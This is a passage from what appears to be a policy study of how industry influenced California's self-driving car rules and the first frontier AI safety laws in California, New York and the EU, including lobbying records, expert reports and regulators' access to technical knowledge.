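The April 2025 draft would have expanded disengagement reporting by having companies that test with a driver report every month instead of every year. The draft deployment rules (California DMV 2025) would also have had applicants report a year's worth of disengagements. The final rules abolished the reports. Aurora, Kodiak, Stack, Daimler's truck division and Volvo's self-driving division criticized the reports, and Plus, another truck developer, endorsed the trade association's comments on them.

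The California DMV openly drew on industry's objections, writing, "The industry is collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting." It accepted the argument that many disengagements are routine and indicate little about safety. It also wrote that the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That seems inconsistent with the old rule's narrower definition and with the DMV's own 2018 advice about planned handovers. The companies' complaints about a broad definition fit the draft better than the old rule.

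Developers were right about the main weakness, though, and people with no stake in their success had made the same point for years. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who often criticizes the industry, has argued that ranking companies by disengagements makes testing more dangerous because it rewards those whose safety drivers hesitate to take over.

A crude measure can still separate very good systems from very bad ones. The *New York Times* reported in March 2018 that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, while Waymo had reported about 5,600 in California. Different definitions of an intervention might explain a tenfold gap, but they could hardly explain a gap of more than 400-fold. Anyone could have seen from the two figures that Uber's cars depended heavily on the person behind the wheel.

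Takeovers matter most in the first phase of testing because they are the main evidence about the software alone. A good safety driver prevents crashes, so a low crash count at that stage reflects both the driver and the software.

The replacement is narrower. When testing with a driver, a company must report monthly every time the driver took over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure." The phrase comes from SAE's standard on levels of automation, and the DMV explains it as a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For each case, the report gives the time, the coordinates and a cause in plain language.

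If the operator in Tempe had been watching the road in 2018 and had steered around Elaine Herzberg, California's old rule would have required Uber to report the takeover, because it was needed for safety. It is less clear whether the new rule would. No part of the car had broken, and the software was working as designed when it kept reclassifying her and discarding her path, so Uber could argue that the system had not malfunctioned. The DMV could reply that its list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests a broader reading. As under the old rule, the company would be the first to judge whether it had to report.

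The DMV did not give developers everything they wanted. Kodiak had proposed aligning with the federal crash order instead of counting disengagements, and Daimler wanted the state to rely on safety cases, crash reports and police notices. The DMV kept monthly reports during testing and added three kinds of data:

- **Miles.** Companies report miles driven every month while testing and every quarter after deployment. California can now calculate crash rates for every permit holder, which federal crash reports alone do not allow.
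- **Immobilizations.** Companies report each time a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it, with the place and the speed limit. San Francisco's firefighters had complained through much of 2023 about driverless cars blocking their way.
- **Hard braking.** Companies testing cars report each time a car in autonomous mode brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and loses at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph).

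For hard-braking events, the DMV dropped the written explanation but kept the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it. If an object is 20 meters ahead and the gap is shrinking by 10 meters per second, the car has two seconds before it reaches the object. An analyst can work that out without relying on the company's account, so the numbers may be more useful than the explanation. The 35 mph threshold is a bigger loss. Most San Francisco streets have lower limits, so the DMV will receive few reports of hard braking in the places with the most pedestrians.

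### The safety case and the industry's checklist

The rules now require a safety case, which California had not asked for before. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the text of the April 2025 draft, listed 14 elements that a safety case should cover, including the conditions in which the car can drive, the company's testing process, its safety management system, cybersecurity and remote operations. Some were quite specific. For example, a company with remote assistants had to give the average and maximum delay in their link to the car.

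This requirement would have been difficult for Uber in 2018, because it had no safety management system to describe. It also partly replaces the third-party driving test that the DMV dropped in 2017. A company must now say which standards it used and explain why meeting them makes its cars safe.

The final version asks for a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and of the evidence, instead of the evidence itself, which the DMV said might be highly technical and voluminous. The evidence has to cover five areas:

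- functional safety, meaning how the car copes when a part fails;
- the safety of the intended function, meaning hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation, as in Tempe;
- risks specific to machine learning;
- cybersecurity;
- operations.

The DMV also deleted the words "completed" and "compliance with the following areas." It explained that a safety case changes throughout a system's life and that no single standard exists for companies to comply with.

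According to the DMV, the core elements reflect the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practices. Ford, General Motors, Toyota and SAE's industry arm founded the consortium in 2019 to write safety practices for companies developing the technology. The consortium's letter on the draft is dated June 30, 2025, three weeks after the comment period closed, but the DMV listed it with the others. The letter can't have been the main route of influence, because the draft already contained the elements. Comparing only the draft and the final text would therefore miss most of the industry's influence on the safety case.

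That influence is not obviously harmful. Engineers who build these cars are well placed to know which topics a company should have to cover, and listing those topics does not set the standard for passing. The more likely problem is that the list leaves out a hazard. If the consortium's members all overlooked one, or all preferred not to discuss it, a regulator that borrowed their list would probably overlook it too. Other lists were available, including UL 4600, a safety case standard that also provides for independent assessment. Koopman was its main author, and it was published by the organization that tests electrical products.

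To address this problem, the DMV's rules now let it have third-party technical experts read a company's safety case, under contracts that protect confidential business information. Howard Posner had recommended something similar in 2012, and the DMV relied on the clause in that year's act that let it consult experts. But the rules don't require the DMV to use outside experts. Its ability to challenge a safety case will depend on whether it pays for reviewers and can find ones who know the technology and do not work for the companies.

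The public will see less of what companies submit under the new rules, which define confidential business information by reference to state law on public records and trade secrets and set out how the DMV will handle it. Companies will therefore have less need to sue as Waymo did, but the DMV and its chosen experts will matter more because few other people will read the full submissions.

The DMV has wide discretion over what it does with a safety case. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, a company applying for deployment must satisfy the department that its system does not pose an "unreasonable risk," but the rules do not define that term. A confident regulator could therefore reject a weak application without a numerical standard, but one that doubts its own judgment may struggle to tell a company exactly what is wrong.

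### What the DMV refused

Truck developers objected most strongly to the rule that keeps driverless trucks off most local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. Aurora argued that the rule did not fit real freight routes and could make it harder for a truck to stop somewhere safe after a fault. Gatik and Daimler saw no safety basis for it, and Stack said its trucks ran safely on similar roads in other states. Several developers wanted the safety case to determine where a truck could go. The DMV kept the rule because of the complexity of residential neighborhoods, school zones and urban cores. It did allow trucks to use such roads on a direct route between places like warehouses, charging stations and terminals.

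The department cited no data for the 25 mph limit, which may have been too cautious. But the department did not need the developers' knowledge to decide that a heavy driverless truck should not detour past a school.

The DMV also refused to drop the minimum test mileage. A company must now complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test cars without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before it can apply to deploy them. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase, and up to 400,000 of those can come from similar roads in other states. Slow shuttles need 10,000. Kodiak and Stack called the thresholds arbitrary, while the trucking company Knight-Swift thought 500,000 miles was too few.

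Testing for the minimum of 50,000 miles provides little evidence about safety by itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety puts the crash rate for human drivers at 4.06 per million miles. A system with that rate would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles and have an 82 percent chance of none. A system that crashed five times as often would still have a 36 percent chance of none. Over 500,000 miles, the two would average about 2 and 10 crashes, a difference the DMV could usually detect. These figures are rough because the institute's benchmark is for cars in the cities where Waymo operates, and a safety driver would prevent many of the crashes in the first phase.

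The thresholds may work better to guarantee some data before each decision than to measure safety. The DMV agrees that mileage alone does not fully represent safety performance. The thresholds could also act as an entry barrier of the kind Stigler described, because established companies have already driven the miles. But unlike the 10,000 miles in the first version of SB 1298, they don't stop a newcomer from starting, since a company can begin testing with a driver before it has logged any miles.

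The DMV said it based the 50,000 figure on test data from companies it had already approved for driverless testing. In 2017 it had usually held firm only when somebody else had written a standard it could adopt. By 2025 it had collected reports from permit holders for a decade and could use them to set its own number. The companies had supplied those figures to get or keep permits, not to influence this rule.

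On most other subjects the DMV worked as it had before. It took its definitions of remote drivers and remote assistants from SAE, its crash reports from NHTSA and its safety case elements from the consortium. When developers complained that a clause went beyond state law, the DMV usually cut it back to match the statute. For example, the draft would have required remote staff to be able to let emergency crews move a stranded car. Makers of cars without steering wheels said they could not comply, and the final rule, like the statute, applies only to cars with an override system.

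The department kept its power to decide whether a car counts as an AV using any relevant information, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, other agencies' reports and the media. This makes it less dependent on companies from the start, because a company could easily avoid a rule that relied only on its own description of its car.

Members of the public had no more success proposing simple rules that required no expertise. One person proposed a public hearing and possible suspension after more than three accidents. The DMV rejected fixed numbers and chose to look at the whole system instead. That was reasonable, because a company with a large fleet would quickly reach any fixed number even if its cars were very safe. A limit on crashes per mile would have avoided this problem, and the new mileage reports would make such a limit possible.

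### What cities and unions got

Cities got more from the legislature than from the DMV. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law by San Francisco Assembly member Phil Ting, gave local emergency officials the power to order driverless cars out of an area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes how the new rules apply the law. A company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message and must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

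The company still has to forward the notice to the DMV, within 72 hours or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The draft counted the time from when the officer issued the notice. Developers pointed out that a notice sent by mail might arrive late, and the final rules count from when the company receives it. A company does not break the rule by failing to forward a notice it never received, but it has to keep its address up to date.

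Local transit agencies won an exemption of their own. The draft barred AVs of more than 10,000 pounds from carrying passengers. Contra Costa's transportation authority and other agencies asked for an exception, as did accessibility advocates and shuttle makers. The DMV now allows shuttles under 14,001 pounds with up to 15 people aboard if a public body or university runs them or is a partner. Since the shuttle makers wanted it too, it is impossible to tell whose letters counted most. But the agencies knew where their bus networks had gaps, which the developers did not.

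The Teamsters, transit workers, machinists and SMART, a transportation workers' union, all sent letters, but the unions lost on the main issue, driverless trucks. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that labor groups had repeatedly backed bills to restrict or ban these trucks, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed at least one. The new rules opened the state to them and let companies earn money from freight while still testing. Buses over 14,000 pounds remain off limits, which protects transit drivers' jobs for now, though the DMV gave safety as its reason.

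Knight-Swift asked the DMV to show how it had estimated the effect on trucking jobs. The department replied that it expected a small initial effect because there were few manufacturers, and that it expected some new jobs at truck terminals. Its reply covered the first year or so but not what would happen to drivers if the technology succeeded.

The trade association's chief executive, Jeff Farrah, welcomed the result, saying that developers now had "a clear, workable path," according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The final rules were more favorable to the industry than the April 2025 draft, with changes made at the industry's request and often for the reasons it gave. They still gave the DMV more data and more ways to intervene than the 2018 rules did. By Carpenter and Moss's standards this is at most weak capture, and even that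 depends on whether the department can use the powers it kept.

### The freeway order

About six months later, the DMV used one of those powers against Waymo, the largest company it regulates. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo car on Interstate 280 trying to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety."

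According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the freeway ban covered both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit but still let the company carry passengers on ordinary streets. The 2026 rules had allowed the DMV to impose immediate restrictions for imminent hazards and to limit where a fleet can operate. In August 2023 the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire truck, and Cruise agreed. Two months later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The freeway ban falls between those two responses in severity, and a regulator may be more willing to act when it does not have to shut a company down.

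Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and its cars had not hit anything. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets while it reviewed its performance, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Its overall safety record did not show that its cars were safe on freeways, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A construction crew on a closed lane is also in danger even if no car has hit anyone.

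The order shows that a regulator can take an industry's advice on what to measure and still act against its leading company. But this was an easy case. The DMV did not need Waymo's data or any knowledge of its software to see that cars should not drive into a closed lane, and a video of the other incident was already circulating. The new reports would have helped little, because the testing reports started no earlier than late August, and a car that enters a closed lane without crashing or getting stuck would not appear as a collision or an immobilization. A police notice could have recorded it, but only if an officer wrote one.

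Deciding when to lift the order is harder. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones on May 18. Waymo then paused freeway service in several cities, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to fix the fault. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the DMV had also imposed restrictions after the May incidents, and the November incidents happened despite those restrictions and the company's corrective actions.

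The DMV now wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo will produce most of it, and the department's rules require it to lift the restriction once the company has fixed the problem. To judge whether the new fix is better than the last one, the department will need to know, or hire someone who knows, how the software recognizes a closed lane and why the earlier change did not work.

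## Who shaped the first frontier AI laws, 2023 to 2026

The companies building frontier AI wrote their own safety rules before any legislature regulated them. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers, including OpenAI. That September Anthropic published a plan that named the dangerous abilities it would test for and the precautions it would take if a model had them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar plans, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish theirs. California, New York and the European Union later built their rules around such plans. Much of the industry's influence therefore came before anyone drafted the rules, as it did with California's safety cases for self-driving cars.

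### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack that an AI model had made possible. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates. The state could sue a developer even if nobody had been harmed.

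On July 23 Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly's appropriations committee a seven-page list of changes it wanted. That list and the amendments Wiener made on August 15 make the company's influence on the bill unusually easy to trace.

| Provision | Bill in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | Bill after August 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | Available for any violation | Only for missing or ignored plans, false statements or imminent danger | Fines only for harm or imminent danger; court orders still possible earlier |
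| Frontier Model Division | New agency | Abolish it | Abolished; three duties moved to an existing agency |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care," judged partly by the quality of the plan | "Reasonable care," judged partly by the quality of the plan |
| Perjury | Penalty for false certificates | Remove | Removed |
| Uniform prices for computing and AI models | Required | Remove | Removed |
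| Description of tests | Before training | Less detail before training | Before deployment |
| Cloud companies' checks on large customers | Required | Remove | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). In a second letter on August 21, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text halfway between its proposed version and the original, and said the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. The written request, the matching change and the sponsor's acknowledgment are better evidence of industry influence than most of the record on self-driving cars provides.

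Others had made some of the same requests as Anthropic. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that backed the bill, credited startups as well as larger companies with the removal of the uniform pricing provision. The amendments also included two changes Anthropic had not asked for. Rules for the companies' outside auditors became binding, and auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could face penalties.

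Anthropic's technical knowledge seems to have helped most with testing. Anthropic explained that training can take months and that a company cannot list every test in advance. Few people outside a developer could have judged that, and the amended bill required the details later. Anthropic also drew on its experience to argue that a 72-hour deadline would distract staff from handling an incident, but the deadline stayed.

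Anthropic argued against the Frontier Model Division on the grounds that the state's agencies lacked firsthand experience with frontier models and might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. That was a fair description of a new agency, but California's DMV knew just as little about self-driving cars in 2013, and it hired PATH. Abolishing the division removed the body most likely to acquire the missing knowledge. The state could still acquire some of it through the existing Government Operations Agency, which would issue guidance, and through a board overseeing that work, which grew from five members to nine, with more expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

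Anthropic proposed instead that companies choose their own precautions but share liability for a catastrophe if their poor plans contributed to it. As with Dickinson's proposal to rely on general law, the threat of damages deters a company less if it could not pay them, and a company may be unable to pay for a disaster that kills thousands of people.

Others thought Wiener had listened to the wrong people. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes to the bill appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" but did little for universities and open-source developers, who release models for anyone to use and modify. But Wiener had exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model. Kevin McKinley of Meta, which releases open-source models, had called the bill "really hard" to fix by amending it.

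In its letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that national security belonged to the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but it did not ask for edits. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also said the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) likewise warned that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Neither opponent's arguments depended on knowing how a model works.

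Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security." This objection differed from the developers' argument. Anthropic had supported the $100 million threshold, and Newsom rejected the claim that California had no role. But he began the message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and a year later he signed a law that also applied only to the largest models. His stated objection is therefore unlikely to fully explain the veto.

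### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report names 24 reviewers of its March 2025 draft, mostly from universities and research centers, and lists none as working for a frontier developer. The final version came out in June after feedback from many sectors.

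The group was independent of the developers but had ties to the industry. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI startup, World Labs, which Andreessen Horowitz helped finance. PATH and Carnegie Mellon had similar ties to carmakers. The group's recommendations show no obvious influence from its ties. Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify" and endorsed published safety information, whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents, and third-party evaluation, meaning review by a body other than the developer or the regulator. They took no position on any bill.

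Wiener based his new bill, SB 53, on the report. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own plans, citing the experts' recommendation on third-party assessment. It delayed the audits until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the field. Amendments on September 5 removed the requirement.

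| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Report serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent |
| New liability for catastrophes | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

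For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million in the vetoed bill to $10 million and then to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* also found that the signed version let companies redact trade secrets and required them to report stolen code only if someone was physically harmed. Its whistleblower protections were also weaker. Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes when a reporter asked in November.

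It is harder to establish who requested these changes than it was in 2024. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributes a change that let companies disclose less detailed information partly to the tech industry. The 15-day deadline matches Anthropic's request of the year before, though others may have suggested it too. No public letter or statement shows who got the audits removed. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and two new political committees had just begun raising money to fight AI regulation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* names Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as backers of one, and Meta as the backer of the other.

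Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few days before it passed, praising its disclosure requirements and contrasting them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But in August 2024 the company had warned that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak plans while facing "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval." It had wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability. SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a company that lies or breaks its own plan, but a company that follows a weak plan faces little risk of a penalty. Anthropic may have preferred a modest law to another veto.

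The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29. Meta called the law a positive step, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

The expert report gives a baseline that the regulated companies did not write, which the self-driving car record mostly lacks. Compared with the report, SB 53 kept published plans, incident reports and some protection for whistleblowers, but lost most of the independent verification. The DMV similarly dropped its third-party driving test in 2017. In both cases, advisers with no product to sell had supplied the basis for an outside check, officials worried that nobody was ready to perform it, and the state ended up relying on companies' own accounts. The comparison is imperfect because Bommasani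 and colleagues endorsed third-party evaluation in general, and the Assembly committee turned this into mandatory audits.

Whistleblowers matter more under a law like SB 53, which doesn't require audits. An employee with legal protection might have told California's DMV what Cruise left out about its 2023 crash. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services depends on companies to report incidents, and an employee may be its only other source for events inside a lab.

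### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. One of its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores, has a master's degree in computer science, so the legislature had some expertise of its own. Bommasani and colleagues noted that an earlier version had included yearly third-party audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it.

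| Subject | As the legislature passed it | After the governor's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as in California |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not release them | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
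| Largest fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State office for frontier AI | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of it follows California's law, so the companies that had bargained over SB 53 benefited twice. The same thing happened when Michigan's restrictive definition of a carmaker appeared in other states' bills. In October 2025, before Hochul acted, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* suggested that New York's bill might have withstood lobbying better than California's. That proved true of the 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's 15 days, but not of the fines or the ban.

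It is hard to trace who requested which changes because Hochul and the legislature negotiated in private and published no intermediate drafts. Companies had lobbied for weaker rules. They had also raised the political risks, since the committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress, but neither fact shows who asked for a particular change.

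New York cut the fines but at the same stage created an office that can write rules and must report on developers every year, so the outcome was not simply a success for industry. California, by contrast, had dropped its proposed agency, partly because the state lacked expertise. An office with the power to question developers may be more useful than a large fine that the state would rarely have enough information to impose.

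### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models and called for a code of practice to explain how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it has a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them researchers, to draft the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI. About a thousand representatives of companies, universities, civil society groups, and governments took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared on July 10, 2025.

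Model developers attended the same large meetings as other participants but also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access while other participants had little chance to speak. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers, who would have to carry it out. It also promised to give the other participants minutes of the workshops, and they could comment in writing on every draft.

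Each side had a reasonable point. The drafters needed to know whether a proposed test was feasible, and a company is more likely to explain that in a small meeting. But a rights group that can only read the minutes later cannot question a company's claim that a measure is impractical. Bruce Breslow's staff in Nevada faced the same problem in 2011, except that Google's competitors were in the room and could at least have objected.

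In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue that successive drafts diluted the code until protections for human rights became optional. In the final version, every developer of the most powerful models must assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, but companies have more discretion over risks such as large-scale discrimination. Civil society groups knew at least as much about discrimination as the developers did, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why they lost. American cities also lost on rules for driverless tests despite knowing as much as the developers.

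OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole final code. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Like Global Automakers' complaint in Pennsylvania, these refusals show that the companies did not get everything they wanted, but the workshops may still have weakened the text.

### What interviews and public comments can show

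Individual bills don't show how common such influence is. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities and civil society, mainly in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

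| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings, dinners and lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts | 9 |
| Deference to status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

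Only one interview mentioned agencies being overloaded with material, the problem Wagner describes. Withholding information came up far more often. Experts cited developers' silence about their training data and OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. This is closer to the Cruise case, where the problem was a missing fact, than to the overload Wagner describes.

Experts also described a pattern similar to that of 2023 and 2024, when companies' voluntary plans gave legislators a model for the law. Wei and colleagues caution that this need not be harmful. A former congressional staffer worried instead that companies like to argue over technical details because they have better statistics, so critics who argue on those terms usually lose.

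The interviews are a good source of possible explanations but a weak measure of influence. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and a count of 15 means that a channel came up in 15 interviews, not that it changed a rule 15 times. A table may have prompted some answers. Companies had no chance to explain their conduct, and the interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

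Birhane and colleagues were more alarmed, calling capture an emergency. They sorted 100 news articles using a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. However, journalists choose what to report, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

The most systematic evidence comes from Tran and colleagues, who collected 13,698 public comments submitted in response to requests by 10 federal agencies. They removed form letters, files without readable text and anything shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its results against 101 comments marked by hand. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter cited, holding comment length constant.

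A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. The gap was widest for research, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies may therefore rely on them to make some of the arguments backed by sources.

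These results count against the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical evidence in public comments, but they do not rule out information capture more broadly. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group, so they may still have supplied the most material overall even though they cited fewer sources per page. Citation counts also miss unpublished evidence. A developer describing its own unpublished test results may cite nothing, yet an agency cannot get those results elsewhere.

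The data leave out two kinds of influence. The first is anything said in private, including the negotiations that produced the final versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The second is company research cited by someone else. Tran and colleagues counted how often organizations cited their own work, and found that 38 organizations accounted for 55 percent of these citations. Of the 38, 13 were civil society groups and only 10 were businesses. But if a university cites a study by OpenAI's staff, the study counts as evidence from the university. Such research could be a large share of what regulators read, since companies own much of the computing power that research on large models requires. Testing that would mean recording who wrote and paid for every cited study.

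The analysis also doesn't cover outcomes, and many of the dockets were requests for information that never became rules, so it cannot show whether agencies found a well-sourced comment more persuasive than a short one from a famous company.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Stigler would have worried about the companies that supported these laws. A large developer that already has a safety team might welcome a rule that forces competitors to hire one. Michigan's 2016 bill and Google's 2011 request for regulation raised the same concern.

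There is some evidence for this in AI. SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*). Anthropic, which already had a safety plan, complained in 2024 that some competitors had none and others were vague about theirs. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that a large company might want to write its existing practices into law so that rivals would have to match them.

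But the bills' texts mostly suggest the opposite. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and Anthropic asked that the bill allow this threshold to be raised, which would have exempted more of its rivals. The September amendments to SB 53 narrowed it to the largest companies. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and Meta criticized it. Anthropic stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, and when it endorsed SB 53 it accepted duties that most of its smaller competitors would avoid.

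Researchers who have looked for such lobbying have found little. Companies' use of policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One of the experts argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars, because the cost already keeps most newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies in general have seldom lobbied for new barriers and have more often exploited existing rules. It describes a greater risk that other industries, such as law, medicine and the media, might press an AI regulator to protect them from competition.

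The risk could grow. A revenue threshold protects startups only while they are small, and a company that crosses it must then meet duties that its larger rivals have had years to prepare for. If legislators add audits or licensing, the cost of compliance will matter more, and the few companies with experience of the rules will be best able to advise on the details.

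## How frontier AI regulators obtain technical knowledge, 2023 to 2026

SB 53 lets California's attorney general fine a developer that breaks its own safety plan, but someone must first detect the breach. Governments have tried or proposed five ways of learning what happens inside AI companies. These differ mainly in who pays the people doing the checking and who can deny them access.

| Source of knowledge | Who pays | Who controls access | Closest arrangement for self-driving cars |
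|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports and safety plans | Developer | Developer | Disengagement reports |
| Government testers | Taxpayers | Developer, unless a law requires access | PATH's work for California's DMV |
| Evaluators a developer invites | Donors or the developer | Developer | The law firm Cruise hired after its 2023 crash |
| Government evaluators inside the company | Taxpayers | Government | None |
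| Licensed private verifiers | Developer | Government, though the developer picks the verifier | The third-party driving test California dropped |

### What companies report about themselves

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. Developers write and pay for all of this material and decide what to redact.

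The reports can contain unwelcome news. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's safety plan, a model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

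But OpenAI wrote that definition, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. It can also change the plan, and in April 2025 it added that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Another developer's top level may mean something different, just as two self-driving car companies could count takeovers differently.

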